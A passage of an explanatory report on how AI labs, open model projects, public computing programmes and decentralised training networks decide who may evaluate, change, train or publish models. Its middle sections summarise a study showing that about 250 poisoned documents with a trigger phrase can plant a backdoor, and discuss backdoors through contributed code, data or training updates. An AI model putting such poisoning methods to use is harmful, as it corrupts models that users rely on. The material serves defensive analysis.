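The investigation at OpenAI supports Krell's worry more directly. Three researchers spent six days on site over three visits and had far more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' results often contained errors or left out important details.

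Evaluators do not have to read everything, however. Suppose a company has 10,000 incident records and one in every hundred shows staff ignoring a safety rule. An evaluator who reads 300 records chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. If only one record reveals a serious problem, the chance of finding it is 3 per cent. A small team can therefore learn a lot about a company's usual conduct but could easily miss a single serious incident unless an employee tells them where to look.

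A small team would gain more from better methods than from a few extra people. Once evaluators have built and checked a test, running it on the next model takes much less time. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Sampling also works only if the evaluators have the full set of records. At OpenAI, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. Evaluators who can search a company's systems themselves are more likely to notice such gaps, which may be the best argument for giving them the same access as employees instead of selected documents.

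## How open projects and public computing facilities admit contributors

Open projects publish much of what an evaluator has to request from a proprietary laboratory. Their harder decisions are who can change the next model and who can use the computers used to train it.

Projects that publish their weights must still decide who may use their training cluster and whose changes to accept. Any number of people can download a model, but cluster time that one person uses is unavailable to everyone else. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their Olmo 3 reasoning model at $2.75 million for 56 days, or about $49,000 a day. At that rate, a faulty change that nobody noticed over a weekend would waste almost $100,000. Thieves also target cluster accounts, and a malicious change could end up in the model that everybody downloads.

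### Four rights

A contributor may need up to four rights, and each can do a different kind of damage.

| Right | What could go wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an experiment | Reviewers waste time on poor ideas | A written plan that others can criticise |
| Change the code or data | A fault or backdoor enters every later run | Review and testing before the change takes effect |
| Start a run | Someone wastes computing time or misuses the cluster | Named accounts, cost estimates and limits on size |
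| Publish a checkpoint | Users receive an altered model under the project's name | A small number of publishers, and a second person's approval |

A project can give anyone the right to propose changes, because a bad proposal wastes only the time it takes to read. The other three rights should go to fewer people, and preferably not all to the same person. The xz-utils attacker could both change the program and release it, so nobody else had to approve the version that contained the backdoor.

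### One contribution to Marin

Marin is a Stanford University project that develops language models in public. In *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) describe it as an "open lab" that shares the whole process of building a model. Marin records every step from the raw data to the final weights, including failed experiments.

Suppose an outside researcher thinks that a new optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights during training, would work faster than the usual one. Marin's guidelines set out what happens next:

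1. The researcher opens a public issue on GitHub. It describes the change, the size of the models and the measurements, and it predicts the result. Because the prediction is public, nobody can quietly alter the hypothesis afterwards to fit the data.
2. The researcher submits the code as a pull request. It has to include a very small version of the experiment that runs on a local graphics processor, and a dry run of the full experiment, which lets reviewers estimate the cost before anyone spends the money.
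3. Reviewers check the code and the results of the small test.
4. If they approve, the full experiment goes ahead. A single file starts all of its jobs, and links in the issue let anyone follow the progress.
5. The results and analysis go into the original issue.

The guidelines give the example of comparing three optimisers on models with 1.4 billion weights and 28 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token, or about 235 billion billion calculations per model. A chip that managed 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 163 hours per model, or 490 hours for all three. At an invented price of $3 an hour, the experiment would cost about $1,500. Reviewers might readily approve that, but the same comparison with ten times as many weights and tokens would cost 100 times as much.

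Marin's approval process is fairly informal, and its guidelines set no minimum number of reviewers. The project advises newcomers to ask for a review on Discord, a chat service, or to tag a maintainer on GitHub. They must first run the project's automated checks, which leave out tests on the live cluster by default. Maintainers are unlikely to accept corrections of spelling or style, and they refuse changes that an AI agent wrote in one attempt, because such a change takes longer to review than to submit.

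Starting the run requires an account. Under Marin's instructions for internal developers, they ask someone, such as the research engineer David Hall, to add them to the project's Google Cloud account as a "Marin Dev". The instructions list no criteria for who may be added. A contributor without an account can propose the experiment and write all its code, but would presumably need a Marin developer to start it on the project's machines. Each job's name includes the username of the person who started it, so the project can trace a wasteful run.

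Marin has a development cluster with tighter size limits than its main cluster. It would suit a new developer's probation, though the instructions do not reserve it for that.

The rights can also overlap by accident. When a developer starts a job, Marin's software passes their Hugging Face access token to the job if they have set one. If that token permits uploads under Marin's name, any code in the job could upload models too, including code from an outside contributor. Reviewers therefore need to read an outsider's code before an insider runs it, and a download-only token would be safer for most jobs.

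Marin has trained a competitive model under this open procedure. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin's base model with 32 billion weights beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tasks. Marin's model tied with Olmo 3 32B in overall win rate, although Olmo 3 was clearly better at mathematics and coding. Marin chose the tests, and Google was promoting the chips that Marin used. The results also do not show how much of the work outsiders did.

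### BigScience, Ai2 and EleutherAI

BigScience, the 2021–2022 international research workshop that produced the language model BLOOM, separated the rights more strictly. It did much of its work on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to BigScience's *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage*, participants discussed experiments on a forum, where they set out the question, the hypothesis and what they would do if it failed. But only certain named people could use Jean Zay. They had to connect from a fixed internet address in France and pass a government background check, which could take a few months and allowed no appeal.

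These rules could have excluded most participants in an international project from its own experiments. BigScience therefore planned to use Jean Zay as little as possible until the final, largest run. Participants were to run small experiments on their own servers if they could, and larger ones on other donated computing time, while a shared spreadsheet recorded who was running what and where. This worked for experiments that fit on ordinary machines, but anyone who wanted to test an idea at full scale still depended on the people with Jean Zay accounts.

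The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models, accepts outside changes to its fine-tuning code, Open Instruct. According to a mirrored copy of the project's contribution guide, tests on graphics processors require Beaker, Ai2's internal computing platform, so outsiders need help from someone with access to Beaker before their changes can pass every test. However, researchers who want to add a new type of model don't have to wait for Ai2 to accept their code. They can point their copy of Open Instruct at their own version of the underlying library and run the experiment on their own machines.

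EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reduced the need for access to its cluster by publishing the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states for its Pythia models. Optimiser states are the extra numbers needed to resume training from a checkpoint. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used these files to restart the training of a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from its halfway point, with different data. The researchers ran it on a British university's supercomputer and needed no account on the machines that had trained the original.

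When a project publishes enough for outside researchers to restart a training run, they can do many experiments, but they gain no right to start jobs on the project's computers or change its code. They still have to find computing time, and a maintainer has to accept their improvements before these reach the official model.

### The contributor ladder

Most training projects also depend on software libraries that other people maintain. Developers use PyTorch to train models and vLLM to run them, so a bad change to either could affect very many projects. Contributors to both libraries can earn wider rights gradually.

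One contribution is enough to qualify for "triage" permission at vLLM Ascend, a sister project that adapts vLLM to Huawei's Ascend chips. According to vLLM Ascend's *Governance*, this lowest level of access lets a contributor manage issues and pull requests but not change the code directly.

In vLLM itself, the people with that right are called committers. vLLM's *Governance Process* explains how someone becomes one:

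1. An existing committer nominates the candidate on a private mailing list, with links to their work.
2. The committers discuss the nomination and vote. Concerns can stop the process, and the group then works out what the candidate would need to do before another nomination. Five lead maintainers decide contentious cases.
3. A two-week period allows for late objections.
4. If nobody raises a serious one and the lead maintainers agree, the nominator invites the candidate to add their name to the list of committers and to the file that records who is responsible for each part of the code. The lead maintainers then grant the permissions.

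Past committers have typically submitted about 30 substantial pull requests and given good reviews of about 10 from other people, though there is no fixed quota. Candidates also need expertise in a particular area. The reviews are useful evidence because committers spend much of their time judging other people's code, a skill that writing code does not demonstrate.

Thirty accepted changes say less about honesty. As with any probation, a patient attacker could behave perfectly until becoming a committer.

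Both libraries give these roles to individuals, not companies, so an employer cannot hand a departing employee's role to a replacement. A committer can also keep their rights after moving to a new employer with different interests. The rule does less to prevent company influence, since a company can pay many employees to contribute until each qualifies.

Projects have less orderly rules for when inactive contributors lose their rights. PyTorch sets no term limits for maintainers, but those who have been inactive for a long time can move to "emeritus" status. Each group of maintainers may decide how long that period is. PyTorch (2026) lists several emeritus maintainers for its neural network module, including Soumith Chintala, one of the library's creators. vLLM also lists emeritus committers, but its governance process sets no period after which a committer becomes emeritus.

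Projects give the title to thank people for past work, but this protects the code only if somebody also removes their write access. An unused account is useful to an attacker because its owner may not notice strange activity. A project could remove write access automatically after six months without a contribution and restore it on request, while leaving the person's name on the list. Few people would then have reason to feel insulted.

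### Protecting the code and the run

Even trusted contributors make mistakes, so projects also restrict what any one person can do. Most keep the official version of their code on a protected branch. GitHub can block a proposed change to that branch until it meets conditions the project sets, usually that the automated tests pass and that someone other than the author approves.

vLLM requires approval from at least one committer, and the people responsible for that part of the code should also review it. When the author is a committer, two trusted people have seen the change. When the author is a stranger, there may be only one. A project that wants two-person review of important code should therefore count only people it already trusts, or an attacker's own account will count as one of the two.

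vLLM's rules also have exceptions. Lead maintainers can merge trivial changes and urgent repairs directly, and can override failed tests when the failure has nothing to do with the change. This keeps a busy project moving, but a thief who took over one of those five accounts might be able to skip the usual checks. Requiring a second lead maintainer to confirm each override within a day or so would cost little time and would expose misuse quickly.

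The automated tests create a risk because they run a stranger's code. If the test machine holds passwords for the cluster, that code could copy them. GitHub therefore withholds a project's secrets from tests of changes that arrive from an outside copy of its code. Open Instruct's guide tells contributors that some of their tests will behave differently for this reason. To run the remaining tests safely, an insider has to read the change before starting them.

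Signed releases let users check that nobody has altered the code or weights since the publisher signed them. However, a signature would not have exposed the xz-utils backdoor, because the attacker was an authorised publisher. A project can reduce this risk by requiring two people to sign each release.

Recording a run in enough detail to repeat it gives outsiders another way to detect tampering. They can resume training from one checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the next. Repeating a whole run is usually too expensive, but they could repeat parts of it. If a run had 100 equal intervals between checkpoints, repeating five would take about 5 per cent of the original computation. If someone had tampered with one interval, five chosen at random would have only a 5 per cent chance of including it, so it makes more sense to choose the intervals in which something odd happened. Small differences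 between machines can make the results slightly different even when nobody has tampered with the run.

A repeat cannot reveal poisoned training data, because the same poisoned data would produce the same backdoor again.

### How few documents can poison a model

The right to add data may be as dangerous as the right to change code, even though one document is a small part of what a model learns from. The main evidence is an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and two universities, which is the source of the earlier figure of 250 malicious documents.

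Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models received more data, as they would in practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each had up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

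The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size when the attack used 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop, but the backdoor worked just as well. For these models, its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data.

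Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The study shows that a small supplier of data could plant a backdoor, but not that one could plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviour might need more documents. Anthropic describes the backdoors as low-stakes in its summary. Souly and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, nor did they test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives realistic safety training. In the Pythia experiment,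 further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

It still gives open projects a good reason to review data as carefully as code, but reading a sample will not be enough. If the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model came from documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents, about one in a million of them poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

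A project can screen data better if it records the origin of every document, because it can then examine new or unknown suppliers more closely than established ones. If it later finds a poisoned document, it can remove everything from the same source and resume training from a checkpoint saved before any of that data was used. Marin treats a change of data as an experiment, so the change goes through the same public proposal and review as a change of code. But reviewers can approve the code that adds a dataset without examining the dataset's contents.

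Records of origin help less with text from the public web, where one site can have thousands of anonymous authors. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, the dataset behind Ai2's first OLMo models. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model. With no contributor to vet, a project has to rely on filtering the data and testing the finished model.

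Datasets can also contain code. By default, jobs on Marin's cluster allow Hugging Face's data-loading software to run code supplied with a dataset. In versions of the software that support this, someone who can add a dataset may also be able to run code on the cluster. Turning the setting off, except for datasets that somebody has checked, would keep permission to add data separate from permission to run code.

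### Applying for public computing time

Researchers who want to train or modify an open model still need computing power that few can afford, so governments offer time on public machines. The poisoning study used one of these, Isambard-AI, which is part of the UK's AI Research Resource.

The US equivalent is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. It combines federally funded supercomputers with services from companies, including credit for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which coordinates NAIRR, says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre with an award of $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026), which will run it.

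*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pilot chose its users. Projects had to involve AI, and everyone on them had to work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Users needed US citizenship only for a few of the machines. Applicants wrote a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two peer reviewers judged whether the project was feasible, whether the team had the right experience and whether it needed the resources. A committee with a representative from every provider then matched successful proposals to machines, and could grant less than the applicants requested.

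The process can take three months, plus up to three weeks to set up accounts. Researchers then have up to 12 months to use their allocation and must make their results openly available. Those who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the companies involved. This could matter to a researcher who plans to criticise a company's model.

Reviewers pay close attention to how applicants calculate computing time. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) discuss a sample request for 18,000 hours on machines with four graphics processors each. The system had 48 of these processors, so the request would have occupied all of them for about two months. They criticise the request because the total does not follow from the applicant's earlier experiments.

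The identity checks are light by comparison. Applicants must use an institutional email address and list every team member, including students, with their affiliations and roles. The pilot publishes each lead researcher's name with the project's title and summary, and requires progress reports and a final report. These steps make it hard to invent a research group, and make a university more likely to notice if somebody misuses its name. But peer reviewers assess whether a project is worth the computing time, and a malicious applicant with a good proposal would probably satisfy them.

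Judging teams on their experience also favours those who have had computing time before. The pilot reduces this advantage with start-up allocations, which last up to three months on one system. Applicants fill in a form and get a decision within two weeks. They can then use their test results to support a full proposal. A start-up allocation works much like probation, but mainly tests whether a team can use the machine well.

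The Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in science, calls for much stricter checks. The White House order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, AI models and federal scientific data. Outside collaborators will have to follow uniform cybersecurity standards and the rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The department must also ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for everyone who seeks access.

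| | Jean Zay, for BigScience | NAIRR pilot | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Selected participants, connecting from France | People at eligible organisations based in the US | Agencies and outside partners |
| Who decides | The project, the facility and the French government | Peer reviewers and a matching committee | The Department of Energy sets the procedures |
| Checks on users | Government background check | Institutional email and a full list of the team; citizenship for a few machines | Vetting to the "highest standards" |
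| Limits on use | The scope of the original grant | 12 months, or 3 for a start-up allocation | None set in the order |

The order does not define these standards, set a deadline for them or provide for appeals. Stricter vetting makes sense for a platform that may hold classified data and companies' secrets. But the same sentence of the order also covers the mission's associated research activities, and the order includes plans for fellowships and internships that give people access to the platform. If the department applied one standard to everyone, a student working with public climate records could face the same checks as a contractor working with weapons data. The department could avoid this by basing each person's checks on the data, models and machines they will use.

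## Training with contributors nobody has vetted

Public computing facilities own their machines, so they choose who uses them. In decentralised training, strangers train one model over the internet on their own machines. The organisers may never learn who these people are, so they check each contributor's work instead of vetting the contributor.

Early training runs still controlled who took part. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the efforts that relied on approved contributors. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), which appeared in the same month as the sahajBERT paper, addresses the danger from dishonest participants.

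### One round of training

Templar is a project that trains models on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public record kept by many computers) that pays participants in digital tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, set out its method, which they call Gauntlet. A round goes as follows:

1. The contributor starts with the current weights and receives a share of the training data.
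2. The contributor's machine trains its own copy of the model for a fixed time and calculates how the weights have changed. This change is the update. The contributor compresses it and uploads it before a deadline.
3. A validator, which is a participant that scores the others, runs quick checks on many updates. It looks for late, missing or malformed files, and for contributors whose copy of the model has drifted from the shared one. Each failure removes a quarter of one part of the contributor's score.
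4. The validator tests a few updates more thoroughly to see whether they improve the model.
5. Every machine combines the same top-rated updates and applies the result, so all of them begin the next round with identical weights.
6. The validator publishes the scores, and the blockchain pays contributors accordingly. Those with poor scores earn less, and the others stop using their updates.

Covenant-72B, a later Templar model with 72 billion weights, was trained with a version of this method. Contributors trained for 20 minutes each round and compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so exchanging them took only about 70 seconds.

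### Averaging updates when some may be false

Averaging, the obvious way to combine updates, can let one dishonest contributor ruin the result. Suppose each update is a single number. If nine contributors send 1 and one sends 100, the average is 10.9.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a remedy called centred clipping, which limits how far each contributor can pull the result. It starts from a guess, *v*, which is normally the previous round's result:

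v_new = v + (1/n) × the sum of (x_i − v) × min(1, T / |x_i − v|)

Here *n* is the number of contributors, x_i is the update from contributor *i*, and *T* is the limit. An update within *T* of the guess counts in full, and one further away counts as if it were exactly *T* away in the same direction.

With *v* = 1 and *T* = 1, the nine honest updates match the guess and add nothing. The false update is 99 away from the guess but counts as 1 away, so the result is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1. The result would still be 1.1 if the attacker sent a million. Real updates contain billions of numbers, but the formula is the same, with |x_i − v| as the distance between two lists.

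The median of the ten updates would be exactly 1, an even better result in this example, but medians also discard unusual honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits, where half the images belonged to one class and a quarter to another. Even with no attackers, methods based on the median learned only those two classes and reached 75 per cent accuracy. Centred clipping did not have this problem.

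Centred clipping works only if most contributors are honest. If six of the ten contributors sent 100, each repetition of the calculation would move the result at least 0.2 closer to 100. But Karimireddy and colleagues proved their guarantee only for runs with at most 10 per cent malicious contributors, though they expect a better proof could raise this figure. In image-recognition tests with 5 attackers among 25 machines, centred clipping usually did better than the alternatives.

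It also needs a good starting value. From *v* = 50, with the same ten updates and the same limit, one step gives 49.2, and it would take about 60 more steps to get close to 1. For a single step to be reliable, *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) requires a starting value about as close to the honest average as a typical honest update is. The honest updates in the example are all 1, so only a starting value of exactly 1 would qualify.

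### Small, consistent bias

An attacker can send 1.5, which is within the limit, so it counts in full and raises the result to 1.05. It would also look ordinary, because honest updates vary when each machine trains on different data. Over 1,000 rounds, the extra 0.05 adds up to 50. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method that considers each round separately can fully correct for this kind of attack.

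One solution is for each contributor to send its momentum, a running average of its recent updates. Suppose honest updates average 1, and each typically differs from that by about 1. An average of 100 such updates typically differs from 1 by only about 0.1, so a contributor whose average is 1.5 stands out, and the organisers can set a much tighter limit on how far a contribution may be from 1.

This protection works only if contributors keep the same identity from round to round. If different contributors could be malicious each time, no method would work, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. A run loses much of this protection if anyone can join under a new name, as in a Sybil attack.

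*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) points out two other weaknesses of centred clipping. It limits the size of a deviation but ignores its direction, and it always measures deviations from the previous result. The paper suggests sorting contributors into random groups and choosing a new reference point for each group.

### Rating contributors by what they improve

Templar's validators test directly whether an update helps. They measure the model's loss, or how badly it predicts a sample of text, then apply a small amount of the update and measure again:

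score = loss before − loss after

If an update lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.49, its score is 0.01. A negative score means the update made the model worse. These scores vary a lot between rounds, even when a contributor changes nothing, so the validator uses them only to rank contributors. It then adjusts each contributor's long-term rating with OpenSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games. In Templar's first run, the validators could compare five contributors per round.

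Updates are public, so a contributor could try to copy someone else's. To detect this, the validator checks whether an update improves the model more on the contributor's assigned data than on other data, as it usually should if the contributor really trained on the assigned data.

The payment formula also discourages people from opening several accounts, because rewards rise with the square of the score. Suppose that scores are proportional to computing power. A person with ten processors who registers once would earn 100 units. If they registered each processor separately, they would earn 1 unit for each, or 10 in total. The formula does not deter people who want to damage the model and don't care about being paid.

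In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could do harm with a single bad update before their rating falls, and that some malicious behaviour could escape detection. Covenant-72B reduces the first risk by scaling contributors' updates to a similar size, so no one can dominate the average of up to 20 updates.

Backdoors are a more serious problem. A contributor could train on poisoned documents alongside the assigned data. The resulting update might earn a good rating by improving the model's predictions of ordinary text, but also plant a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem. Checking the work is therefore a good way to catch faulty machines and people who want to be paid for doing nothing, but a much weaker defence against someone who does useful work and adds something harmful to it.

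### Checking generated samples

In some runs, contributors supply text instead of updates. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes one such run, in which the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model. Contributors received the latest weights and used them to generate attempts at tasks. Validators checked these attempts, and separate training machines calculated the updates. Contributors had less power over the model than in Templar's runs, because they influenced the weights only through the attempts they supplied.

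A dishonest contributor might save money by generating samples with a smaller model. To prevent this, INTELLECT-2 uses a method called TOPLOC, in which the contributor sends a fingerprint of the model's activations along with the text. The validator runs the text through the correct model and compares fingerprints. Because two processors can round numbers slightly differently and produce completely different ordinary hashes, TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar fingerprints for similar inputs.

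The check is much faster than generating the text again because a validator that has the whole reply can process all its tokens together instead of one at a time.

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text. A contributor could still generate ten attempts and submit only the one they preferred, and the fingerprint alone would not reveal this.

### Which runs admitted anyone

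Organisers often call their runs open, but several have used an approved list. The table covers runs that trained a model from scratch.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants |
| Consilience (Psyche) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion (estimate) | Anyone |
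| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone who signed in and passed technical checks, up to 60 machines at a time |

Psyche is a decentralised training network from the AI company Nous Research. The descriptions of Consilience and INTELLECT-1 come from Lidin and colleagues, who run a competing project and have an interest in stressing the difference. When they tested the models, Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25 per cent, but they used a checkpoint from the first run of an effort that was still under way.

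Templar-1B did about as well as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. The comparison is not exact, because nobody measured how much data Templar's contributors used.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, with 80.6 per cent against 84.3. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, so these results show that the method works at a large scale, but they don't show that it can match today's best models.

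At least 70 contributors took part in Covenant-72B, and on average the validator selected 17 of the 24 who submitted updates in each round. Contributors didn't need approval, but the project expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre processors. The hardware would have excluded most individuals as effectively as an approved list.

Pluralis Research made the opposite choice for Pluralis-8B, which it trained over 40 days in May and June 2026. Contributors could use a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but they also needed a fast connection and 80 gigabytes of system memory. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls the run "permissionless", although contributors had to sign in and an admission service could check that they were running unmodified software. The service issued short-lived credentials, so the company could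 remove someone by not renewing theirs.

The run admitted 208 of 612 would-be contributors, counted by internet address. Most rejected requests arrived when the run was full. Those admitted had usually waited for hours, and their machines kept leaving and rejoining, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the run. Even so, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional data-centre benchmark. Its training loss stayed close to that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster, though the comparison covered less than half as many steps.

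The company kept its own machines in every part of the model, and only those machines did the averaging. This made the run more reliable, but it also means the results do not show how well the system would work without a trusted operator.

### Splitting the weights among contributors

In Templar's runs, every contributor holds a complete copy of the weights. This reveals no secrets, because the project publishes the weights anyway. A developer that wanted to sell access to its model could not use this method unless every contributor's machine had a trusted execution environment.

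*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed a way for contributors to own a model jointly without any of them being able to take it away. They would earn rights to use the model in proportion to the computing they supplied. Pluralis put part of this into practice with Pluralis-8B, which it divided into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held one of the five middle stages, which together contained 20 of the model's 32 layers. The company ran the first and last stages itself and also had machines in the other five, so it could presumably assemble the whole model even if no contributor could.

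Splitting a model into stages does not stop contributors from obtaining all of it if they can leave, rejoin and collect a different stage each time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes making stages collected at different times incompatible. As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 3 and the next begins by multiplying by 4, so together they multiply by 12.

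| Time | End of first stage | Start of second stage | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| After a change by a factor of 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| After a further change by a factor of 5 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |

At any one time, the two stages work together correctly. But someone who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change would get 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, which is wrong. In a real model, the stages use large tables of random numbers instead of 2 and 5, then discard them. Each table for Llama 3.2 1B has about 4 million entries, too many for an attacker to guess.

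An attacker could still try to repair the mismatched pieces with more training. When Long and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, it took at least about 60 per cent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch to the same quality. That would be a strong deterrent for a large model, but the 2024 proposal required extraction to take more computing than training from scratch. The protection added only 1.6 per cent to training time in one test.

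Long and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations on single machines, with fairly small models. They assume that most participants are honest, and they did not test attacks that exploit clues such as timing. An attacker who saw the activations for the same input at two different times might be able to calculate the missing table, although Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. The settings that Avraham and colleagues list for Pluralis-8B do not include these changing tables, so that run is not evidence that the tables work on a larger model.

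If the method worked, it would also keep the weights from people with good reasons to see them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would prevent some safety evaluations and could help people host harmful models without fear of a takedown. They suggest having a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, but this would provide only black-box evidence.

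### Deposits

A project can also deter Sybil attacks and other abuse by asking contributors for a deposit, which they lose if they do bad work.

The deposit needed depends on how often the checks catch bad work. Suppose an attacker would gain $10,000 from a harmful update that went unnoticed. If the checks catch 90 per cent of such updates, the attacker would lose money on average with a deposit of just over $1,100. The deposit has to exceed $40,000 if they catch 20 per cent, and has to be almost $1 million if they catch 1 per cent. Deposits are therefore least useful against a well-hidden backdoor, which the checks would rarely catch.

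Large deposits also exclude some honest contributors without stopping wealthy attackers. A student with a good graphics card could not put up $40,000, but a government that wanted to plant a backdoor could easily do so and treat the money as a cost of the operation. Honest contributors would also risk losing their deposit by mistake. If the checks wrongly penalised 1 in 100 of them, they would lose an average of $400 each on a $40,000 deposit.

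Bittensor requires a deposit, or stake, from validators, who can face penalties for dishonest or faulty scoring. Deposits seem better suited to validators than to contributors, since there are fewer validators and each has more power. But in the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the largest stake also chose which contributors' updates everyone would use. A rich attacker could therefore have bought influence over the run as well as a place in it. Lidin and colleagues called this selection rule a simplification that later versions could remove.

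A project could hold back ordinary contributors' first few weeks of earnings instead of asking them for money in advance. Someone without savings could then build up a deposit by working, although they would have to pay for electricity and hardware before receiving anything.

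## When laws and governments decide who gets access

Organisations do not always have the final say over who may use their models and training systems. European regulators can demand access to a model, and the US government can forbid a company from granting it. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish good-faith research, can protect people who test a model without asking permission.

### The EU Code of Practice

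The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

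Developers that sign must have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer gives them "adequate" access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their prompts and results without permission, which helps evaluators keep their tests secret.

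A developer can do without external evaluators in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It must score no higher on quick tests of ability, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- The developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

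The developer makes both judgements itself but must justify them in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The second exception could reward a developer for offering unattractive terms, because the search is more likely to fail if few evaluators accept them.

The Code's main weakness is that it does not define adequate access. It mentions activations, gradients, logits and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues devised their three access levels partly to fill this gap. Until the AI Office defines adequate access, an evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies can argue that this is inadequate but cannot cite a rule that entitles them to more.

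The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can do this through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights, so an open project may have already done most of what the Code requires. Developers must also publish the criteria they use to assess applications. A proprietary developer still chooses the evaluators, and this part of the Code gives rejected applicants no way to appeal.

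The Code's security measures also include background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get read or write access to unreleased weights. Its commitment to give evaluators adequate access is subject to these checks.

### When the Commission evaluates a model itself

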